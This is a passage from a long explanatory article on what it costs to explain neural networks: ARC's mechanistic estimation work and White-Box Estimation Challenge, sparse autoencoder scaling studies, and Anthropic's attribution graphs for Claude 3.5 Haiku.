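The other test compares an estimate's error with the amount of computing it uses. Sampling runs the network on random inputs and averages the results, and its typical error falls with the square root of the number of runs. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 runs give a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and 40,000 runs give about 0.1. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, which corresponds to a power law with an exponent of 0.5. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computing.

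The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such an estimate always exists, given suitable advice about the network's structure. This test is easier to work with than surprise accounting, and the centre generally considers it easier to pass.

### From 10 parameters to 432

The family of networks the centre has studied longest reads a list of numbers one at a time and outputs the position of the second-largest. These are recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step and carry a few hidden values forward.

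The smallest has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons, and reads two numbers, so it just has to find the smaller one. Its error rate is about 1 in 13,000. Because its neurons use the ReLU rule, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedge-shaped regions, and inside each region the difference between the two outputs has the form

$$\Delta = a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$$

where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and a₀ and a₁ are positive. If a₀ and a₁ were equal everywhere, the network would be perfect, since the difference would change sign exactly where the two numbers are equal. In four regions they are unequal, but in a direction that does no harm. In the other two they agree to within about one part in 2,048, and this small mismatch accounts for the errors. The surprise adds up as follows:

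- The signs of all 10 parameters, and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four harmless regions costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality in the other two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is about 40 bits. The researchers think this plausibly matches the optimization that went into the network, so they are fairly comfortable calling the network fully understood. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. They also learned from the calculation how to set the weights by hand to get a network that makes no errors.

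This method checks every region, which works for six regions but quickly becomes impractical as the network takes more steps. Each neuron can be on or off at each step, and each new step can divide the existing regions again, so the number of regions grows exponentially. If each of ten steps multiplied the number of regions by four, there would be about a million regions, and a single yes-or-no check in each would take about a million bits. A network of 432 parameters stored at 32 bits each contains fewer than 14,000 bits, so training could not have put more than that into it. The explanation would be far longer than the network it explains, and sampling would take much less computation than checking every region.

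The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. Even at this size, checking every region was too inefficient to count as understanding. The researchers found approximate symmetries that let one check cover several regions, and their estimate was about as efficient as sampling. They believe they more or less understand this network, but are less sure than with the smaller one. They also built an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

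The network with 432 parameters has 16 hidden neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for features in it instead. One neuron approximately tracks the largest of the numbers before the latest one. Others compute the maximum with a particular item left out, minus the latest number. Leaving out an item is useful because it changes the maximum only if that item was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. For the list 3, 9, 5, the maximum stays at 9 unless the 9 is left out, in which case it becomes 5.

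The researchers explained five neurons in this way. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and the approximations become less accurate for the more complicated neurons. They also built a network by hand that uses the same idea and reaches 99% accuracy with 22 hidden neurons. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one, so knowing a good method for the task didn't help them explain how the trained network does it. They also couldn't turn what they knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. The Alignment Research Center would regard an estimate that matches sampling on this network as a major breakthrough.

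This partial explanation is detailed by the standards of most interpretability research. It identifies individual neurons, gives formulas for them and shows how the weights produce those formulas. But it fails a stricter test because the centre asks what the whole network does on average, and the unexplained neurons and accumulated errors both affect the answer.

### Wide random networks

The centre has since concentrated on untrained networks with random weights. It hopes to estimate these well first, then update the method as training adds structure. In 2026 its researchers published an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which consist only of ordinary layers of neurons. The algorithm uses the weights to estimate the average output over random inputs, and it is more efficient than sampling in wide networks.

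If the total input to a ReLU neuron follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The formula gives this average directly, while sampling would need about 21,000 runs to get within 1%. In a wide network, each neuron's total input is a sum of many contributions, so it nearly follows a bell curve. The algorithm carries a description of these curves from layer to layer.

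The simplest description contains each neuron's mean and the correlations between neurons. More detailed descriptions add cumulants, which measure how far the neurons' values depart from a bell curve, such as whether they lean to one side. Each layer adds new departures and transforms those from earlier layers. According to Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

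An entrant in that contest, replying to the write-up *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, measured the depth at which plain sampling catches up with a simple weight-based method that uses the same amount of computing. Sampling caught up before 24 layers in the narrowest networks, which had 64 neurons per layer, but took at least 48 layers in networks with 1,024 per layer. Wider networks are therefore easier to estimate from their weights, even though they have many more parameters.

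For a time the centre hoped to prove that mechanistic estimates could outperform sampling rather than only match it. If the squared error is added up over all computing budgets, the total for sampling is infinite. The researchers conjectured that some mechanistic estimate always has a finite total, which requires a slight but lasting advantage over sampling. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates with this advantage for several kinds of problem. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and the team verified it in the proof checker Lean.

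The matching sampling principle has not been refuted. But even if it is true, it implies only that understanding will do no worse than sampling, and on some problems understanding may do no better. The centre had spent about a person-year on the stronger conjecture. Hilton and colleagues now consider that a strategic mistake, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon be able to solve such a formal problem.

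### Understanding against clever sampling

In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which the centre ran with the competition company AIcrowd, anyone could try to improve on these methods. Entrants submitted programs that take the weights of a random network and estimate the average output of each neuron in the last layer. The main score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used. This share has a minimum value, so that an inaccurate program can't win by using very little compute. According to AIcrowd, the final ranking comes from running the programs again on new networks, so scores on the public leaderboard are provisional. Entrants may use sampling, although the centre strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid it.

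Phase 1 used networks with 32 layers of 256 neurons. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* acknowledges that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, partly to make weight-based methods more competitive.

The table shows public scores in billionths, where lower is better. Scores from different phases aren't comparable. The Phase 1 figures come from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey written with the help of a language model. *Everything we tried* (504aldo) reported the Phase 2 figures around 10 September, five weeks before the phase closed.

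| Phase | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sampling | 647 |
| 1 | Team Puffi's weight-based entry | 1,650 |
| 1 | Team Puffi's entry made for score | 91 |
| 1 | Top entry, method unpublished | 18 |
| 2 | Sampling | About 1,200 |
| 2 | The centre's simple weight-based baseline | 393 |
| 2 | 504aldo's weight-based entry, ranked about tenth | 5.4 |
| 2 | Top entry, method unpublished | About 2.7 |

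Most of the strong published entries in Phase 1 chose their inputs more carefully than plain sampling does, pairing each input with its opposite so that some errors cancel and spreading the inputs very evenly over all directions. Several teams arrived at the same set of 66,048 directions. One entrant proved that, for an idealized version of these networks, no other fixed set of that size with non-negative weights could reduce the expected error by more than about 0.02%.

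Many of these entries also used the network's weights. They skipped neurons that stayed off in trial runs and calculated the first layer exactly. Team Puffi's high-scoring entry corrected its sampled answer with a weight-based estimate of the ninth layer, which cut the error by 17.6%. The team's purely weight-based entry did 18 times worse. They write in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* that they submitted it because they wanted to try something more mechanistic. In Phase 1, using the weights helped mainly by reducing the computation needed for sampling or making it slightly more accurate.

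The same weight-based entry also shows that more detail isn't always the best use of computing. Adding a full fourth cumulant to the standard method takes about 200 times as much computation as Team Puffi's compressed version, which kept only a few numbers from that cumulant. On a matched set of networks, the compressed version still had about half the error.

Cutting detail in the wrong place, however, increased the error. According to jamesrahenry, one team removed neurons that rarely fired in trial runs. Removing a few did no harm, but a slightly stricter cutoff doubled the squared error while making the network only about 7% narrower.

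In Phase 2, weight-based methods did far better than sampling. 504aldo, working alone with Claude writing all the code, beat pure sampling by a factor of about 200. 504aldo's final version used about 11 times as much computing as the centre's baseline and had 1/185 of its squared error. Sampling would have needed 185 times as much computing to reduce the error that much.

But after the fourth listed version, counting the baseline, the error stayed almost the same while seven later versions cut the computing in half. The method keeps the third cumulant and a rough substitute for the fourth, and the remaining error comes from what it leaves out, which sets a floor for the method. The leading entry was already below that floor, so a better method exists, but 504aldo doesn't know what it is. Combining the weight-based method with sampling is unlikely to explain its lower error, at least in the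 forms 504aldo tried, which fell far short of what was needed.

A weight-based program isn't necessarily mechanistic in Winer's sense. 504aldo's program includes a table of 16 numbers fitted to eight sample networks, and anyone who relies on it has to assume that other networks will resemble those eight. The fitted numbers save a lot of computing, but 504aldo admits that nobody yet knows why they work.

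### What counts as the length of an explanation

These studies count length in different ways, which affects how long an exact explanation appears to be. Gross and colleagues count the full record of the calculation, because the argument that justifies it is always tiny by comparison. By this measure, running the four-number network on every input is an enormously long proof. If they counted only what someone has to write down, the same proof would be short, because it would contain just the 8,300 weights and an instruction to try every input.

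Counting only the text would therefore make exact explanations look very short, even though nobody would learn anything from them. Counting operations avoids this but makes good explanations look long. Even the proofs that use 2²¹ operations require about 250 per weight, although the mechanism they rely on can be stated in one sentence. The extra operations are needed to check that nothing else in the network makes that sentence false. Hendrycks and Hiscott's paragraph-long explanation would be an attempt to describe a mechanism, while Greenblatt's demand for 99% is closer to asking for these checks as well.

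Surprise accounting instead counts the facts that someone had to look up in the weights and that could have turned out differently. It doesn't count deductions from those facts, however long they take. The explanation of the 10-parameter network takes 40 bits, compared with 320 bits for the weights at 32 bits each. An explanation could do well on this measure and still be useless in practice because the deduction takes too long. The centre's other test addresses this by counting computation.

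A computer can easily do a long calculation, but a long list of separate facts is hard for a person to remember or use. An explanation with few facts and a lot of calculation may therefore be the most practical kind for a safety test, even if no one could follow every step.

### From tiny networks to large ones

The 432-parameter network is discouraging for anyone who wants a complete explanation of a language model. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation of one would have to cover this ability as well as everything else. The centre considers fully understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a large model.

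However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The four-number transformer has almost 20 times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network, yet researchers understand the transformer much better. The transformer passes its input through one attention layer, while the smaller network applies its weights ten times in a row, and each step changes what the next one works on. In the contest, too, extra layers hurt the weight-based estimates and extra width helped them. A large language model is very wide, which should help, but it also has many layers and produces its answers one token at a time, so its computation can be extremely long.

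Tiny networks may also mix more functions within each neuron than larger networks do. Cammarata found that smaller versions of InceptionV1 had coarser neurons, and a network with only 16 hidden neurons has few to devote to separate functions. If larger networks separate functions better, part of a larger network could be simpler to explain than the 432-parameter network suggests. This would help less with showing that the remaining errors are harmless than with describing mechanisms, because a larger network also has more places for errors to arise.

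Random networks have the opposite limitation, because they contain no learned mechanisms. Success with them shows that researchers can control errors across many layers, but gives little guidance on how to describe what training adds. Winer plans to detect new structure as it appears during training and use it to keep the estimate accurate. The amount of structure to track would then depend on how much the network learns, from none in a random network of any size to a large amount in a language model, which has learned something from almost every subject people write about.

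## What each added feature buys in large language models

A language model contains far more learned structure than a tiny network, and since 2023 researchers have mainly used sparse autoencoders to list it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic trained much larger ones on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. By training autoencoders of several sizes on the same activations, researchers can measure what each increase in size achieves.

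### How a sparse autoencoder works

At a chosen point in a network, the activations for one token form a list of numbers, x. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, calculates how active each feature is. Its second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions in proportion to those activities:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activity, which can't be negative. If every direction has length 1, training minimizes the average over many tokens of

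$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active features, and λ sets how much it counts.

Suppose that x is (3, 4), the offset is zero, λ is 1, and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activating the first two at strengths 3 and 4 reconstructs x exactly, with a penalty of 7. Activating only the third, at strength 5, also reconstructs x exactly, but with a penalty of 5, so training favours it. Reducing its strength to 4.5 lowers the total loss further, to 4.75, because the penalty falls to 4.5 while the squared error rises to only 0.25.

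The example also shows a fault called shrinkage, in which the penalty makes active features too weak. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) write that they believe shrinkage significantly harmed their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty from their GPT-4 autoencoders and instead kept only the k most active features for each token.

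Neither version of the objective measures whether a person can understand the features. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that if two features always occur together, no objective based on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

### What larger dictionaries recovered in 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the running state halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many of the added features were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary's features were dead, compared with 65% of the largest dictionary's. The largest was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11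 times as many working features.

Better training solved most of the problem of dead features. Gao and colleagues started the encoder's weights as a copy of the decoder's and gave dead features an extra training signal. Only 7% of the 16 million features in their largest dictionary for GPT-4 were dead.

They also fitted a formula for the error that remains once training has converged. With 32 active features per token and n features in the dictionary, it is approximately

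$$E = 0.20 + 1.49\, n^{-0.163}$$

where an error of 1 is what someone would get by always guessing the average activation. The table shows the formula's predictions for two settings. The row for a billion features extends the curve well beyond the dictionaries they trained.

| Features in the dictionary | Error with 32 active per token | Error with 128 active per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
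| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

With 32 active features, halving the error above the floor takes a dictionary with about 71 times as many features. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to finish training grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features in the dictionary, and the computing for each token grows in proportion to n. A dictionary 71 times as large therefore takes about 1,100 times as much computing to train. Allowing more active features reduces the error with much less computing, but it lengthens the description of each token.

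Gao and colleagues were initially unsure that the error would have a floor. They suggest that some activations may be noise, or may have structure that a sum of a few features can't capture. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that with these models the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows.

Reconstruction errors alone reduced GPT-4's performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing. The team then used GPT-2 small to test how much performance survives when explanations replace the features too. They described each feature by short patterns of tokens, calculated how active it should be from those patterns alone, and put the calculated values into the model. This explained more of the model's performance than knowing only which token tends to follow which, which is a weak baseline, though the patterns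 were also very simple. Larger dictionaries explained more of the performance than smaller ones.

More specific features need more careful descriptions. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that it activates on every "stop" scores well on OpenAI's 2023 automated test, because the test penalizes false alarms much less than it rewards finding the cases where the feature fires. They warn that this kind of mistake becomes more serious as dictionaries grow. Larger dictionaries therefore have more descriptions to check, and each one may also take more work to check.

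### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues looked for features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100–200 concepts in each group. Common concepts usually had their own feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working features. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working features.

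Even the largest dictionary had many gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. However, a combination of features can represent a concept that has no feature of its own. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

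If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of each concept to learn it, the training text must grow in proportion to the number of features. Finding concepts ten times rarer then takes ten times as many features and ten times as much text, or about 100 times as much computing. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding all of them, in all layers, would take much more computing than training the model had. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic called finding a full set "cost-prohibitive" with the techniques of the time. A dictionary of features only has to be built once, however, and finding a feature for a particular concept then usually takes only one or a few well-chosen prompts.

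Storage is a burden even for smaller models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, analyzed 844 of them, covering every layer of two models. The larger model's running state is a list of 3,584 numbers. Its largest dictionaries have about a million features, each with 3,584 weights in the encoder and as many in the decoder. One such dictionary therefore has about 7.5 billion weights, compared with about 9 billion parameters in the whole model. Gemma Scope has dictionaries this large for only three of the model's 42 layers. Saving the activations used for training takes even more space. At 16 bits per number, the activations for a billion tokens would occupy about 7 terabytes for one layer and 300 terabytes for all 42.

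### Why the returns follow a power law

Rarity can explain the shape of the cost curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that a model has a long list of separate features, and that the i-th most common one occurs with frequency

$$p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

where α is positive. If each feature needs one place in the dictionary, an autoencoder with N places does best by learning the N most common features. The remaining error comes from all the rarer ones, and their frequencies add up to an amount proportional to N to the power −α.

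If α is 0.5, a dictionary has to be four times as large to halve the error. The feature at rank 100,000 is a thousand times rarer than the one at rank 1,000, so learning it reduces the average error by a thousandth as much. Returns diminish in this model even though the method works perfectly, because each new feature, though just as real, occurs less often than the last.

Michaud's earlier work applied similar reasoning to language models themselves. In that theory, a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are needed to predict the training text, and its loss falls as a power law if the skills' frequencies also follow one.

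A rare feature can still matter a great deal, like the one for the production of biological weapons in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary.

The theory's assumptions are hard to check. Michaud and colleagues measured how often features activate in two Gemma Scope dictionaries and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They suggest from this that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. But in their formula the exponent should be 1 + α, so the measured values would make α negative and the predicted error curve impossible. The measurement covers only ranks from 100 to 10,000, so frequencies may fall faster past rank 10,000. How often an autoencoder's features activate may also poorly reflect how often the model's own features occur.

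### When one feature becomes eleven

The features added in a larger dictionary often represent parts of something the smaller dictionary already had, although the simple theory also assumes that each one represents something new. Researchers call this feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The larger dictionaries also had features for new things, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart among the nearby features of the smallest.

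Splitting is useful to someone who wants finer distinctions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for those that start with a small l. They consider this harmless because both features are easy to recognize. But someone who only wants to know whether a model is representing San Francisco has to find and combine eleven features, and may not know whether any are missing.

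If features are split far enough, a perfect score becomes meaningless. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation with a single active feature by having a separate entry for each possible activation. Such a dictionary would not capture anything that different activations have in common.

### When a specific feature takes cases from a broad one

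Chanin and colleagues found a more serious problem, which they call feature absorption. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction included some of the direction for starting with S.

This happens because training penalizes active features. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1. Representing the word "short" with both features gives a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing midway between them can reconstruct the same activation at strength 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. Since every "short" starts with S, the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by leaving the broad feature off whenever the specific one is on.

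An experiment with four artificial features reproduced this. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four places recovered all of them perfectly. In a second version of the data, one feature occurred only when a more common one was also present. The autoencoder then stopped activating the common feature in exactly the cases where the rarer one was present, and added the common feature's direction to the rarer one's. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

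They also confirmed that absorption affects what the language model does. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but when they first took the starts-with-S part out of the feature's direction, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the "short" feature was carrying the information about the first letter.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity didn't solve it. No autoencoder feature detected first letters as well as a simple classifier trained on labeled examples. First letters matter little in themselves, but they are easy to check. If a feature for deception failed in the same way, it might activate on most lies but not on one kind of lie that had its own feature. A larger dictionary has more of these specific features, so a broad feature could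 have more exceptions that its label doesn't cover.

### Readable features in untrained networks

A convincing label may also reveal little about what a model has learned. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The random copies couldn't predict text.

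A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used the explanation to judge whether those tokens had activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, and the score fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

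Heap and colleagues suspect that the text is part of the reason. Most words and subjects appear rarely, and a random network may preserve enough of this pattern for an autoencoder to find it. Many features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. Unlike in the random networks, features in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if the model builds more abstract concepts from layer to layer.

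The features of a trained model may reflect real learning, but the usual scores can't show that they do. If a dictionary ten times as large produces ten times as many features with good labels, many of them could be describing the text rather than what the model learned. Changing a feature and observing the model's behaviour gives better evidence. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for addition to be active, Claude 3 Sonnet gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, as if the function added them. Few of the millions of features in a large dictionary have been tested this way.

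### The error that larger dictionaries leave

The floor in Gao and colleagues' formula could mean that some error will remain however many features researchers add. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this error, mostly with autoencoders for Gemma 2. They tried to predict the error from the original activation, using only weighted sums of its numbers. These predictions accounted for 15% to 72% of the error's variation, depending on the autoencoder. They called the rest nonlinear error.

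In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew more than tenfold, provided that the number of active features per token was unchanged. All the improvement came from the predictable part of the error, which suggests that this part contains the features not yet learned. Large and small dictionaries also did worst on the same tokens, so a small dictionary could be used to predict where a larger one would do badly.

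New autoencoders were trained separately on each part of the error to test whether the nonlinear part contained ordinary features. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its target less well than the one trained on the linear part, and its features were harder to interpret. Still, each part of the error, including the nonlinear part, made the model's predictions worse roughly in proportion to its size.

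Choosing the feature activities by a more careful search, instead of relying on the encoder, reduced the nonlinear error only slightly. Predicting the missing part from autoencoders at earlier points in the network reduced it more. Some of the error that seems irreducible may therefore come from studying each layer alone, which a larger dictionary for that layer would not fix.

### Curved features

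Another possible cause is that some features span more than one dimension. For example, a model might represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An autoencoder can describe the circle with four features, pointing right, left, up and down. A point halfway between right and up needs two active features, each at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41. Adding a feature that points straight at it reduces the penalty to 1. More features around the circle can reduce the penalty for other points in the same way, even though the first four already captured the circle.

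When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of features. They then supposed that the loss on a curved feature falls as n to the power −β, where n is the number of places it occupies in the dictionary. If β is larger than α, the number of different features found still grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If β is smaller, common curved features take up a growing share of the places. In one simulation with a single curved feature, a dictionary with 100 million places contained only 3 million different features.

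When every feature is curved, the number of features found grows as the dictionary size to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α). If α is 0.5 and β is 0.05, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only about five times as many features. Michaud and colleagues measured β near 0.05 on the surfaces of spheres with six to eight dimensions.

But they also found a good reason to doubt that this happens in practice. Every point on those spheres was the same distance from the centre. When they let the distance vary, which is more realistic because a feature can be strongly or weakly present, the autoencoder stopped benefiting after about two places per dimension. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's researchers publish, likewise counts a multidimensional feature as linear only if, among other things, scaling it changes its intensity.

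If many features lay close together along the same curve, their directions should be almost identical. Michaud and colleagues found few such features in the Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined. They found many more in an autoencoder for InceptionV1, though these could be duplicates rather than features spread along a curve. They leave open whether real autoencoders waste much of their capacity by fitting many features to one curve.

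### What changed in 2026

Gao and colleagues fitted their formula at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues fitted it, at first without a floor, to each of the 68 layers in two Gemma 2 models, and found that larger dictionaries help much more in some layers than in others. They also measured the shape of the activations in each layer. Curvature and intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the activations vary locally, mattered most. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 87% of the variation in returns between layers when they predicted each layer from the others. Measures of shape also predicted returns in whole blocks of unseen layers better than any formula based only on a layer's depth.

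Most of these layers had dictionaries in only two sizes, too few to tell whether the error would keep falling slowly or level off. So the researchers also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces whose curvature and dimension they could set separately. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the differences in how quickly the error fell. Curvature was the best predictor of how much error remained with the largest dictionary, explaining 51% of the differences by itself. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

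Covering a curved surface with flat tiles gives a rough idea of why curvature and the number of dimensions both matter. Each tile leaves a gap at its edges, and the gap is larger where the surface curves more. Halving the width of the tiles takes twice as many tiles along a line, four times as many on an ordinary surface and about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions.

It is uncertain whether any error would remain with an arbitrarily large dictionary. The largest dictionary in the artificial test had only 4,096 features, and the researchers could estimate this remaining error, or floor, at only six layers of the real models. Among those six, the layers with more curvature and higher intrinsic dimension did have higher floors.

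Researchers could still measure shape first and then use their computing on the layers where added features are likely to help. The measurement needs very little data. Zaher and colleagues made it from 50,000 activations per layer, compared with the 40 billion tokens in OpenAI's largest training run.

Where neurons already give sparse explanations, as Arora, Wu and colleagues found, researchers could train an autoencoder only for what the neurons miss.

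## The cost of explaining how parts work together

A dictionary of features lists a network's parts, but to explain a behaviour, researchers also have to work out which parts affect which others. Labels for single neurons therefore did not satisfy critics such as Hilton.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. Among 1,000 parts there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs, about 166 million groups of three and about 41 billion groups of four. If each description by an AI agent cost 23 cents, describing the parts would cost $230, the pairs about $115,000 and the groups of three about $38 million.

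Most of these combinations probably have no effect. If each part affects only ten others, 1,000 parts have at most 10,000 connections, and doubling the number of parts only doubles that maximum. Few parts are active at once, which reduces the number of combinations further. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a dictionary of 30 million features for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about 235 are active for each token. The whole dictionary has about 450 trillion pairs of features, but a ten-token prompt activates only about 2,350 features, which form fewer than 3 million pairs.

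Listing the connections that matter across all prompts is harder. A transformer's features all read from and add to the same running state, so nearly every pair has some weight between them. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such weights probably have no effect in practice, but nobody can tell this from the weights alone.

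### From GPT-2 to Chinchilla

In 2022, researchers published the indirect-object circuit, an early attempt to explain a whole interaction between parts of a language model. When a sentence mentions Mary once and John twice, some attention heads in GPT-2 small detect the repeated name, others reduce the attention it gets, and a last group copies the other name to the output. The researchers found these steps largely by hand, guessing at a path and changing activations along it to test the guess.

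Automatic Circuit Discovery automated much of the search for circuits in 2023, and gradient-based methods then reduced the computation required. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these methods find the important parts and connections but don't interpret them. Later work also used smaller parts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) added modules to GPT-2 small to make the effects of features on one another strictly linear, and used them to find new details in the indirect-object circuit.

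In Google DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small, finding the parts of a circuit was easier to scale up than understanding them. The study tested whether circuit analysis could explain how the model answered multiple-choice questions by letter. The usual methods still located the attention heads that mattered. Some of these heads seemed to identify the right letter by its place in the list, but this explained only part of what they did once the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

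One way to avoid repeating the work for every model is to show that a small model and a large one use the same method. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests for this by altering parts of each model outside its circuit, then checking whether the two models' activations differ more from each other than from those of their own altered versions. On the indirect-object task, similarity scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies likewise found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

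Sun and Toneva conclude that someone who understands how Pythia-160M does this task doesn't need to interpret the 2.8-billion-parameter version separately. But the test requires knowing which parts of each model belong to the circuit, so researchers still have to find the circuit in both models. Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that circuits in larger models have more components even when the method is the same.

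### How an attribution graph works

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in March 2025, show which features affected which others as a model produced one token. Researchers make and test a graph in five steps.

1. They train a replacement for the model's neuron layers. This is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the running state at one layer and contribute to the output of that neuron layer and all later ones. Attention stays as it was.
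2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns. They then add error terms to the replacement so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, these errors and the possible outputs.
3. They calculate the connections. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is its activity times a weight. If a Texas feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2.
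4. They prune the graph, keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence on the output. Influence multiplies along a path, so if half of an output's input comes from one feature, and 40% of that feature's input comes from another, the path between them carries 20%.
5. They group nodes with similar roles into "supernodes" and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

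The third step avoids most of the combinatorial problem because separate contributions add up, so nobody has to examine groups of three or four. But the sum describes only this prompt. Suppose a feature receives 3 from one source and 4 from another. If it activates only when its input exceeds 5, it needs both sources, but if the threshold is 2, either is enough. The two connections have the same strengths in both cases, so they alone don't show what would happen if one source were missing.

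### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its introductory example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorized this answer, or it could have identified the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to features that promote saying "Austin". The word "capital" leads to features for saying a capital, which also promote "Austin". Dallas also connects directly to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step method.

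Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for saying a capital, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model output something other than a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model output "Sacramento".

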